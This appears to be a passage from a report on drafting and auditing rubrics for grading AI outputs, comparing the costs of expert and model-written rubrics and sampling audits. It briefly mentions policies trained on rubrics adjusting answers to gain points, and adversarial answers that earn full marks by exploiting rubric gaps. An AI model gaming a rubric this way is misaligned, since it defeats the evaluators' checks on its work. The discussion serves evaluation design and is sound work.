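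Jiang and colleagues therefore seem to be right that models resemble each other more than people do, though the original reference exaggerated the effect, as Schaeffer and colleagues point out. Davey and colleagues also found that repeated answers from one model scored 0.857, so switching models produced more variety than asking the same one again. This is a reason to draft rubrics with several model families.

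Similar wording is poor evidence that two rubrics miss the same criteria, though. A program that scores overall meaning would rate two warfarin rubrics as almost identical even if only one included the simvastatin warning, and rubrics with different styles and subjects could both lack that warning.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested whether models that write similar answers also make the same mistakes. They measured how similar 38 models' open-ended answers were, then counted the wrong answers the models shared on ten separate benchmarks. Similarity of meaning made almost no difference. On a scale where 0 is chance, the shared-error score was 0.141 for pairs of models whose answers were closest in meaning and 0.139 for pairs whose answers were furthest apart.

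A measure based on file compression did better. A compressor saves space by finding repeated patterns, so two texts that compress much better together than separately have patterns in common. After Tieman and Markou corrected for how often each character appeared, shared errors fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar. A developer could use this measure as a quick guide to choosing model families, but the relationship is weak, and even the least similar pairs shared more errors than expected by chance.

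A little direct evidence comes from rubrics themselves. Chen and colleagues' survey of rubrics cites a finding by Siro and colleagues that criteria from one model are consistent with each other but differ greatly between models. This suggests that the models' gaps overlap only in part, though lists with different contents can still leave out the same requirement.

Models may also still know something that they all omit. Most answers about time used the image of a river, but some used other images. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the request to ask for something less obvious, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, although the number of different ideas did not clearly rise. Similarly, a reworded prompt may bring out a drug interaction that every model's usual draft omits.

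### Sources that could fill a common gap

People probably share fewer blind spots with models than models share with each other. Human forecasters' errors are less correlated than models' errors, which supports this, although those correlations are between people, not between people and models. Experts also have knowledge that nobody has written down, and they may know the local clinic.

Human experts are not fully independent of the models, however. A pharmacist learned from textbooks and guidelines that are probably in the models' training data too. A nurse who runs a blood-thinner clinic might add more because she sees what goes wrong after patients get home.

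Experts who use models every day may also start to think of the same points as the models, even if they write their criteria before seeing a draft. Nobody seems to have tested this with rubrics, but the crowdworkers who copied GPT-4's labels show how strong such influence can be. Some supposedly human work may also come directly from a model. Schaeffer and colleagues collected human answers for comparison but dropped them because they suspected that models had written most of them. A team may therefore need to check that its experts write their first lists without a chatbot.

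Experts can also help without writing every rubric. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models currently need at least a little human input, because CheckEval, which starts from human-written criteria, performed best. A pharmacist could write one rule for all questions about medicines, such as "check every drug the patient mentions against every other". A model following that rule would find the simvastatin interaction if it knew about the interaction or could look it up.

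*RubricRAG* also reuses expert work. For each new question, a search program retrieves expert rubrics for similar questions, and the generator reads them before writing its own. With 20 retrieved rubrics on HealthBench, the share of physician criteria with no close match in the generated rubrics fell from 56.4% to 41.2%, but the generated rubrics were also more repetitive.

This probably overstates how much of the gap retrieval filled. The generator, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, also improved when it read rubrics for unrelated questions, as the ratings of a model judge show:

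| What the generator read first | F1 |
|---|---|
| No examples | 0.521 |
| Physician rubrics for random questions | 0.548 |
| Physician rubrics for similar questions | 0.558 |
| The same, with reasoning switched off | 0.567 |

With reasoning left on, random examples produced nearly three-quarters of the gain. They could not supply knowledge about the question, so they probably helped by showing how physicians word and weight criteria. Wording may also explain part of the 15-point fall in unmatched criteria. Without examples, over half of the criteria fell below a similarity of 0.2, even though the model judge's ratings averaged around 0.5. The figures therefore seem to measure shared words more than shared meaning.

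In one example, a woman in labour at a small rural health post with no surgery unit asks what to do if complications arise. Without retrieved rubrics as examples, the generator wrote general criteria about urgent transfer and warning signs. With them, it added criteria about preparing for transport, monitoring mother and baby during the wait, and taking account of the post's limited resources. It still omitted two physician criteria that could save a life: raising the hips if the umbilical cord slips out first, and massaging the womb if the mother bleeds heavily after the birth. It also rewarded having a birth plan, which is not much use to someone already in labour.

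The physicians' rubric also had faults. It gave 7 points for saying that light pressure may help a prolonged labour, but deducted 10 for advising light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions. Retrieval passes on errors like this along with useful criteria. It also can't supply a requirement that experts left out of every similar rubric.

*RubricRAG* retrieves only rubrics, so its results do not show how well retrieving guidelines or other documents would work. In principle, these documents could fill gaps that no expert rubric covers, and they can include safety warnings issued after the model's training data was collected.

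A rule to look up every medicine in the question would help a model draft a rubric, just as it would help a judge check an attack. But a model can overlook details even when it has the right documents, as the missing names and figures in the legal tasks show. A national guideline also won't include local facts, such as the patient's clinic being closed on Fridays.

**Observed outcomes.** A harmful result can expose a gap that no expert, model or guideline author anticipated. If patients later reported muscle pain after following advice that had earned full marks, a developer could discover the simvastatin interaction from their reports. In other fields, a gap might become visible when a court rejects a contract clause or a software fix fails a month after release. No published work appears to have built per-item rubrics from such outcomes.

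Evidence from outcomes is slow to arrive, and someone may suffer the harm before the criterion exists. Rare harms are also hard to detect. Suppose that one in 500 patients who follow the bad advice develops serious muscle damage. A developer would have to track about 1,500 of them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, and then trace it to the advice. Existing records, such as complaints, court cases and reports of drug side effects, avoid some of the delay because the harm has already happened. An expert could turn the recurring problems in them into prompts for new rubrics.

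## When is the extra expert time worth its cost?

Independent drafting for every task is probably worth the money when a missing requirement could seriously hurt someone and the model has no document that states the requirement. For other tasks, a team can review the model's drafts and have experts write their own lists for a random sample, to see how much the reviewers miss. No published study seems to have timed both methods on the same tasks, so any comparison has to combine prices from separate projects with assumed times.

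### What expert rubrics have cost

Published figures differ widely, mostly because they cover different work. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) tracked the hours of 20 clinicians who wrote rubrics for AI-drafted medical notes. *LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports payments to legal experts for a benchmark of Chinese legal questions. Wang and colleagues give the hours for ProfBench. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a Chinese medical benchmark, gives the size of HealthBench for comparison with its own.

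| Project | Expert effort | Work included |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical notes | 17.7 minutes, or about $29.50, per accepted rubric | Reading the case, ranking notes, writing about five criteria, checking scores |
| LexRubric | About $154,000 for 872 items | Reference answers and rubrics from three experts per item |
| ProfBench | 10–20 hours per task | Writing the task and 15–60 criteria, annotating models' answers |
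| HealthBench | 262 physicians | 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations |

The cost of each clinician-written rubric depends on which rubrics are counted. The clinicians spent 919 hours, which Shah and colleagues priced at $100 an hour and divided by 3,108 accepted rubrics, giving about $30 each. The study used only 1,646 of these, so each rubric in use cost about $56. The hours also cover many failed attempts, since only about half of the 5,797 rubrics the clinicians created passed the acceptance test.

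OpenAI's o3 wrote 823 rubrics for the same cases for about $14, or $0.02 each, more than a thousand times cheaper than the clinicians' rubrics. The prices aren't directly comparable, because the clinicians' rubrics had passed a test and o3's were used without one.

LexRubric paid each expert between $44.10 and $73.50 per item, and an item cost about $177 on average. The team then discarded a quarter of the items, including those whose rubrics still could not separate strong answers from weak ones. Including the money spent on discarded items, the remaining 649 cost roughly $237 each, or about $12 per criterion.

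Wang and colleagues report the hours experts spent on ProfBench but not their hourly pay. Legal experts recruited for *JudgmentBench* (2026) typically earned $100 to $150 an hour, and at that rate a ProfBench task would cost $1,000 to $3,000. Some of the lawyers in JudgmentBench worked unpaid through their firms' pro bono programmes, so a project with a low budget can still use a lot of expert time.

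HealthBench's figures show its scale but not its cost. At $6 to $12 per criterion, the range in the clinical and legal projects, its criteria would cost roughly $290,000 to $580,000. This estimate is rough because a criterion for a short medical conversation may take more or less time to write than one for a clinical note or a legal question.

### Do model rubrics rank notes as clinicians' rubrics do?

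Shah and colleagues argue that cheap rubrics can handle much of the evaluation, because they rank notes in about the same order as clinicians' rubrics do. They tested this on Hyperscribe, Canvas Medical's software for turning a recorded consultation into entries in the patient's record. The 823 cases consisted of 736 segments of real consultations and 87 synthetic ones.

For each case, two clinicians worked separately:

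1. Each clinician read the transcript and the patient's history, then compared three to five notes from different versions of the software and chose the best and the worst.
2. The clinician wrote weighted criteria, starting either from a blank page or from a rubric already filled in from the case.
3. A model scored the two chosen notes three times. The team accepted the rubric only if the lowest score of the best note was above the highest score of the worst one.

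The team then tested seven versions of Hyperscribe. Each version produced ten notes per case, and the team compared how the clinicians' rubrics and the model's rubric ranked them. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

| Versions of Hyperscribe | Agreement between two clinicians' rubrics | Agreement between a clinician's and the model's |
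|---|---|---|
| First four | 0.47–0.57 | 0.34–0.44 |
| Last three | 0.38–0.43 | 0.42–0.46 |

With the later versions, the model's rubrics agreed with a clinician's as well as another clinician's did. But that level of agreement is low. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.42 means two rubrics put about 71% of pairs of notes in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.

Shah and colleagues give two reasons for the change. The first is that later notes were better and their scores bunched near the maximum, which made them harder for anyone to rank. They also suggest that the model's rubrics improved, but o3 wrote only one rubric per case, so apparently only the notes changed.

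Some of the agreement also came from a requirement that every rubric include one criterion on completeness and another on not repeating what the patient's record already contained. The model's rubrics had four to six criteria, so these two made up a third to a half of each. Canvas Medical employed several of the researchers and paid for the clinicians' work, though the team planned to release the data for others to check.

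The result is still useful for a company that wants to know whether a new version of its software writes better notes. But it does not show that the cheap rubrics cover rare, serious requirements, because a ranking can stay the same even when the rubric lacks a vital criterion.

Suppose ten replies to the warfarin question all fail to mention simvastatin. Adding the simvastatin warning to the model's five-line draft, with a weight of 5, raises the maximum score from 15 to 20. No reply earns the extra points, so the order stays the same and tau is 1. If one reply gives the warning, the new criterion could at most move it from last place to first. That would reverse 9 of the 45 pairs, for a tau of 0.6, which is still higher than the typical agreement between two clinicians.

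Averages make such omissions even harder to see. If the model left out something vital in 2% of the 823 cases (about 16), the median tau would hardly change. The acceptance test has a similar weakness, because a rubric that omits something important can still pass if the best and worst notes both lack it.

Training is also a harder test of a rubric than ranking. The ten notes came from systems that had never trained on these rubrics, whereas a policy trained on a rubric repeatedly adjusts its answers to score more points. Karkehabadi and colleagues cite two studies in which a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons did not reliably predict how good the trained policy would be. The editing tests by Skalnes and colleagues likewise showed that an answer can gain little from satisfying a generated rubric even when rank correlations are moderate.

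Finally, a note-writing system has a transcript to work from, while a system answering the warfarin question has no such source. Shah and colleagues asked whether a note recorded the consultation faithfully, not whether the clinician made the right decision.

### Cost per criterion gained

The price of a rubric does not show what the extra money bought. A better measure is the added cost of a method divided by the valid criteria that no cheaper method found, weighted by the harm of missing them:

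G = (C₂ − C₁) / Σhⱼ

C₁ is the cost of the cheaper method, and C₂ is the cost of the more expensive one. The sum covers only the criteria that the more expensive method added, and hⱼ is the harm of missing criterion j.

Suppose reviewing the model's warfarin draft costs $25 and independent drafting costs $75. The pharmacist's own list adds the simvastatin warning, with a weight of 5, and the advice on muscle pain, with a weight of 3. The extra $50 divided by the combined weight of 8 is $6.25 per unit of harm. If the same $50 added two criteria to a packing list rubric, each with a weight of 1, the cost would be $25 per unit.

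A criterion should count as a gain only if a second expert accepts it, because experts' unaided criteria often need correcting. A vague criterion should count as missing until someone makes it specific. The team should also set the rules for harm weights before it knows which method produced which criteria. Otherwise, the people who paid for the expensive method may be tempted to give its criteria high weights.

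### A hypothetical comparison for 1,000 tasks

The figures in this comparison are invented, apart from the hourly rate, which is the one Shah and colleagues used. Suppose that:

- an expert costs $100 an hour
- reviewing a model's draft takes 15 minutes, or $25
- independent drafting takes 45 minutes, or $75, including the comparison with the model's draft
- a reviewed rubric lacks two valid criteria that independent drafting would find
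- one in 20 of these missing criteria is serious and has a harm weight of 10, while the others have a weight of 1

The invented prices are plausible. LexRubric's average of $59 per expert, which also covered a reference answer, is close to the assumed $75. Review may well be faster than drafting, since the developers in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework* typically changed only a small part of each draft, but the size of their edits doesn't show how long they spent reading.

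In the sampling plan, experts review all 1,000 drafts, and other experts write independent lists for a random 100 tasks. The team then spends another 30 hours ($3,000) turning the faults it found into general criteria for the other 900 tasks. Suppose these criteria recover 30% of what is missing from those 900 drafts.

| Plan | Expert cost | Missing criteria recovered | Serious ones still missing | Added cost per unit of harm, compared with the row above |
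|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review every draft | $25,000 | 0 | 100 | |
| Add independent lists for a random 10% | $32,500 | 200 | 90 | $26 |
| Add general criteria based on the sample | $35,500 | 740 | 63 | $4 |
| Independent drafting for every task | $75,000 | 2,000 | 0 | $22 |

The sample is poor value if the team uses it only to repair 100 rubrics, because most of its value comes from showing what to fix in the others. General criteria appear to be good value, but this depends on the assumption that they recover 30%. If they recovered only 5%, they would cost $23 per unit of harm, compared with $16 for going on to full drafting.

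The plan with the lowest cost per criterion may not be good enough. After the general criteria are added, 63 serious requirements are still missing. Recovering them through full drafting costs another $39,500, or about $630 each, even if the ordinary criteria are worth nothing. That would be a small cost if the policy will advise thousands of patients, but hard to justify for a chatbot that suggests recipes.

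The zero in the last row means only that the rubrics include every requirement an independent expert would find. They could still lack others that neither the expert nor the model would think of.

### How the sample measures what review misses

Each sampled task needs both methods, or there is nothing to compare:

1. The team draws the 100 tasks at random before anyone reads the drafts.
2. One expert follows the independent drafting procedure, locking a list before seeing the model's.
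3. Another expert reviews the model's draft as usual, without knowing that the task is in the sample.
4. A third expert decides which criteria on the first expert's list are valid and missing from the reviewed rubric.
5. The team adds them to the rubric and records the type of task and the kind of fault.

The reviewer should not know about the sample because people may take more care when they expect someone to check their work. The reviewer would then miss less in the sample than in the other 900 tasks.

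Reading more drafts cannot replace the independent lists. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove a similar point about document searches, such as a lawyer's search for relevant emails. Labeling the selected documents, no matter how many, cannot by itself put a useful limit on how many relevant ones the search missed, so someone also has to sample the documents it left out.

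Rubrics are harder to audit because there are no rejected criteria to sample. An expert has to come up with the missing criteria from memory, so the estimate covers only what that expert would find. One expert may leave out a lot. When Zheng and colleagues asked physicians to answer 285 cases, the answers met only 34% of the criteria in the rubrics. Busy people write short answers and don't try to cover every criterion, but the low figure is still a reason to have two experts draft criteria for some of the sampled tasks. Capture-recapture can then give a rough estimate of how many criteria both missed.

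If a sample of 100 tasks reveals 200 missing criteria, the other 900 probably lack about 1,800. Serious omissions are rarer, so the estimate of their number is less precise. If 10 of the 100 tasks have one, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 18%, or roughly 45 to 160 of the remaining tasks.

Finding no serious omissions in the sample would be encouraging, but it wouldn't prove that there are none. With 100 of 1,000 tasks sampled, up to 28 of the others could still have one at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out ten or more would take a sample of about 260 tasks. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no audit method can do much better in their setting, because the number of labels needed grows in proportion to the size of the unsearched pool divided by the number of misses to rule out.

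### Which tasks need full independent drafting?

The sample can also show where to spend more expert time. Suppose 20 of the 100 sampled tasks are questions about medicines, and eight of the ten serious omissions are in their rubrics. The team could then have experts draft the rest of the medicine rubrics independently and leave the other rubrics as they are.

| Remaining tasks | Number | Cost of independent drafting | Serious omissions expected | Cost per serious omission found |
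|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 180 | $13,500 | 72 | about $190 |
| Everything else | 720 | $54,000 | 18 | $3,000 |

Eight out of 20 comes from a small sample, so the true rate for medicines could be from about 19% to 64%. Even the low end is above the upper limit for the other tasks, about 9%, so the decision is fairly safe. If the team already suspects that a type of task is dangerous, it should sample more of those tasks from the start.

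For some types of question, the team does not need to wait for the sample. Experts should draft every rubric independently when one missed requirement could cause death, prison or a large financial loss, and no source document states the requirements. Such cases would include many questions about drug combinations, emergency symptoms and legal deadlines. A new field with few expert rubrics to learn from is also a strong candidate, because the team cannot yet tell what its reviewers tend to miss.

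Having an expert review the model's list is more reasonable when the task itself supplies most of the requirements. A request for a 200-word summary in Spanish specifies the length and language, and a transcript or a known software fix supplies many more requirements. High stakes may still justify having the expert write an independent list, but the expert is less likely to find something the model could not have known.

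Whether the extra expert time is worth its cost also depends on how the rubric will be used. A team comparing two products can tolerate a gap in the rubric that affects both equally, but the same gap does more harm in training, especially when the policy is already strong.

### Turning faults into general criteria

When one rubric is missing a criterion, others often have the same kind of gap. If several rubrics in the sample leave out a patient's other medicines, a model can take the pharmacist's rule of checking every drug against the others and apply it to all the medicine questions. The model should turn the rule into specific criteria, such as "tells him to stop simvastatin during the course", because a grader may not know which interactions to look for. An expert then needs to check only the new criteria.

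Karkehabadi and colleagues used a similar method to learn from the expert rubrics of their 16 development tasks. They removed the names and figures from each criterion and kept the operation the reader had to perform. One criterion covered whether a company was paying a related party more than the market rent, and by how much a year. In the reusable version, the reader extracts the rent from the contract, finds a documented market rate, judges whether the difference matters, and calculates the annual excess. The 16 rubrics yielded 2,263 such requirements in 48 broad groups.

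Experts can also write general rules before they start on individual questions. For LexRubric, legal experts agreed on standards for eight common situations, such as urgent procedural risks, missing facts and differences between jurisdictions, then wrote some criteria from those standards and others for the particular question. RubricArmor likewise suggests sharing each defect confirmed in adversarial testing across similar questions, instead of finding it again every time.

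A short list of general criteria is unlikely to replace most case-by-case work. Zheng and colleagues had a bank of 73 shared criteria for ClinConsensus, but about 42% of the criteria in their 2,500 cases appeared in only one case, and about 60% appeared in 20 cases or fewer. Many of these named a particular drug, dose or laboratory threshold. A model given a broad rule might have produced some of them, so the figures do not set a firm limit on what general criteria can cover.

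The team should test its general criteria on a fresh random sample. It drew the criteria from the first sample, so testing them there would make them look better than they are. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari likewise insist on separating the labels used to design a search from those used to certify it. In the hypothetical plan, writing independent lists for another 30 tasks would take 22.5 of the 30 hours allowed for general criteria.

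### The cost of extra drafts and adversarial rounds

Model drafts cost almost nothing compared with the expert time needed to read them. At $100 an hour, one minute of an expert's time costs $1.67, about as much as 80 rubrics from o3 at $0.02 each. Longer rubrics from stronger models cost more, but for most teams the main expense will still be deciding which criteria to keep.

If an expert takes 20 seconds to judge a criterion, judging the four single-source criteria in the warfarin pool takes 80 seconds and costs about $2.20. This adds two needed criteria to the rubric. Few other uses of expert time are likely to be such good value.

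But at the same speed, reading one of the large pools that Karkehabadi and colleagues built for legal tasks would take about two to two and a half hours and cost roughly $190 to $270. That is more than LexRubric paid three experts to write reference answers and rubrics for one item.

More drafts of the same kind are an especially poor use of expert time. In that study, they recovered at most about one more criterion for a typical rubric of 62, while each new way of searching the documents recovered roughly four to six. Once the expert rejects nearly everything new, a team should stop adding drafts and try a different source or search method.

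Automatic filters can shorten the list, but they require extra grading. *Rubricon* tests each candidate criterion on eight sample answers and grades each answer three times, which comes to about 2,500 grading calls per task for a pool of 103 criteria. Its developers recommend using the fewest criteria that do the job, because extra criteria raise the cost of human review and add noise from the grader.

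Adversarial testing needs more model calls than drafting does. For a rubric with five criteria, RubricArmor needs about 14 calls per successful attack, ten of them for grading, and nearly 100 calls in total if every round succeeds. In practice, *RubricArmor* found that costs grew quickly over the first three rounds and then levelled off, because testing stopped early for more than half of the questions.

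These calls probably still cost less than the expert time needed to check the results. If a pharmacist takes three minutes to read an attack and decide what is wrong with it, seven attacks take 21 minutes and cost $35, which is more than the $25 assumed for reviewing the draft. For ordinary tasks, she could read only the attacks that a model judge confirmed, plus a random sample of those it rejected. For dangerous tasks, she should read every answer that earns full marks.

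Extra drafts are therefore the better place to start when the expert has only a few minutes. Adversarial testing makes more sense after the drafts have been merged, because otherwise the expert may spend three minutes finding a gap that another model family's draft would have filled in 20 seconds. No published study seems to have compared the two using the same amount of expert time.

### Review at scale in OfficeTown

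*OfficeTown* (Wei, Ying and colleagues, 2026) shows how much material a team of reviewers can handle. The project simulated professional organisations to produce realistic work tasks. A model drafted the rubrics from each task and its source files, and a model-based review then checked them for errors, overlaps and missing requirements. The project then brought in 71 experts from eight professional fields.

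The experts' records cover 1,051 candidate tasks and 32,274 criteria, about 450 per expert. The experts made 3,842 recommendations to edit, remove, merge or split criteria, which would affect about 12% of the criteria if each recommendation concerned a different one. They also rated each criterion's importance on four levels, from critical to optional, and these ratings could be used as the harm weights in a cost calculation.

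The reviewers seem to have been well qualified, since they said they were familiar or very familiar with the kind of work in 98.9% of the 1,011 recorded assessments. But the low rate of changes, like the small edits in the patch study, could reflect either good drafts or reviewers anchoring on the drafts.

The number of recommendations doesn't settle this, because it covers only changes to existing criteria. Reviewers were also asked to identify missing requirements, but Wei and colleagues do not include these in the 3,842. After the review, the team adapted the tasks and selected criteria to produce the final 406 tasks and 4,836 criteria. They did this without another round of human checks, so an expert's addition could have been lost at that stage.

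Independent lists for a random 5% of the candidate tasks would have given a direct estimate of what the reviewers missed. At the hypothetical price of $75 each, the 53 lists would have cost about $4,000.
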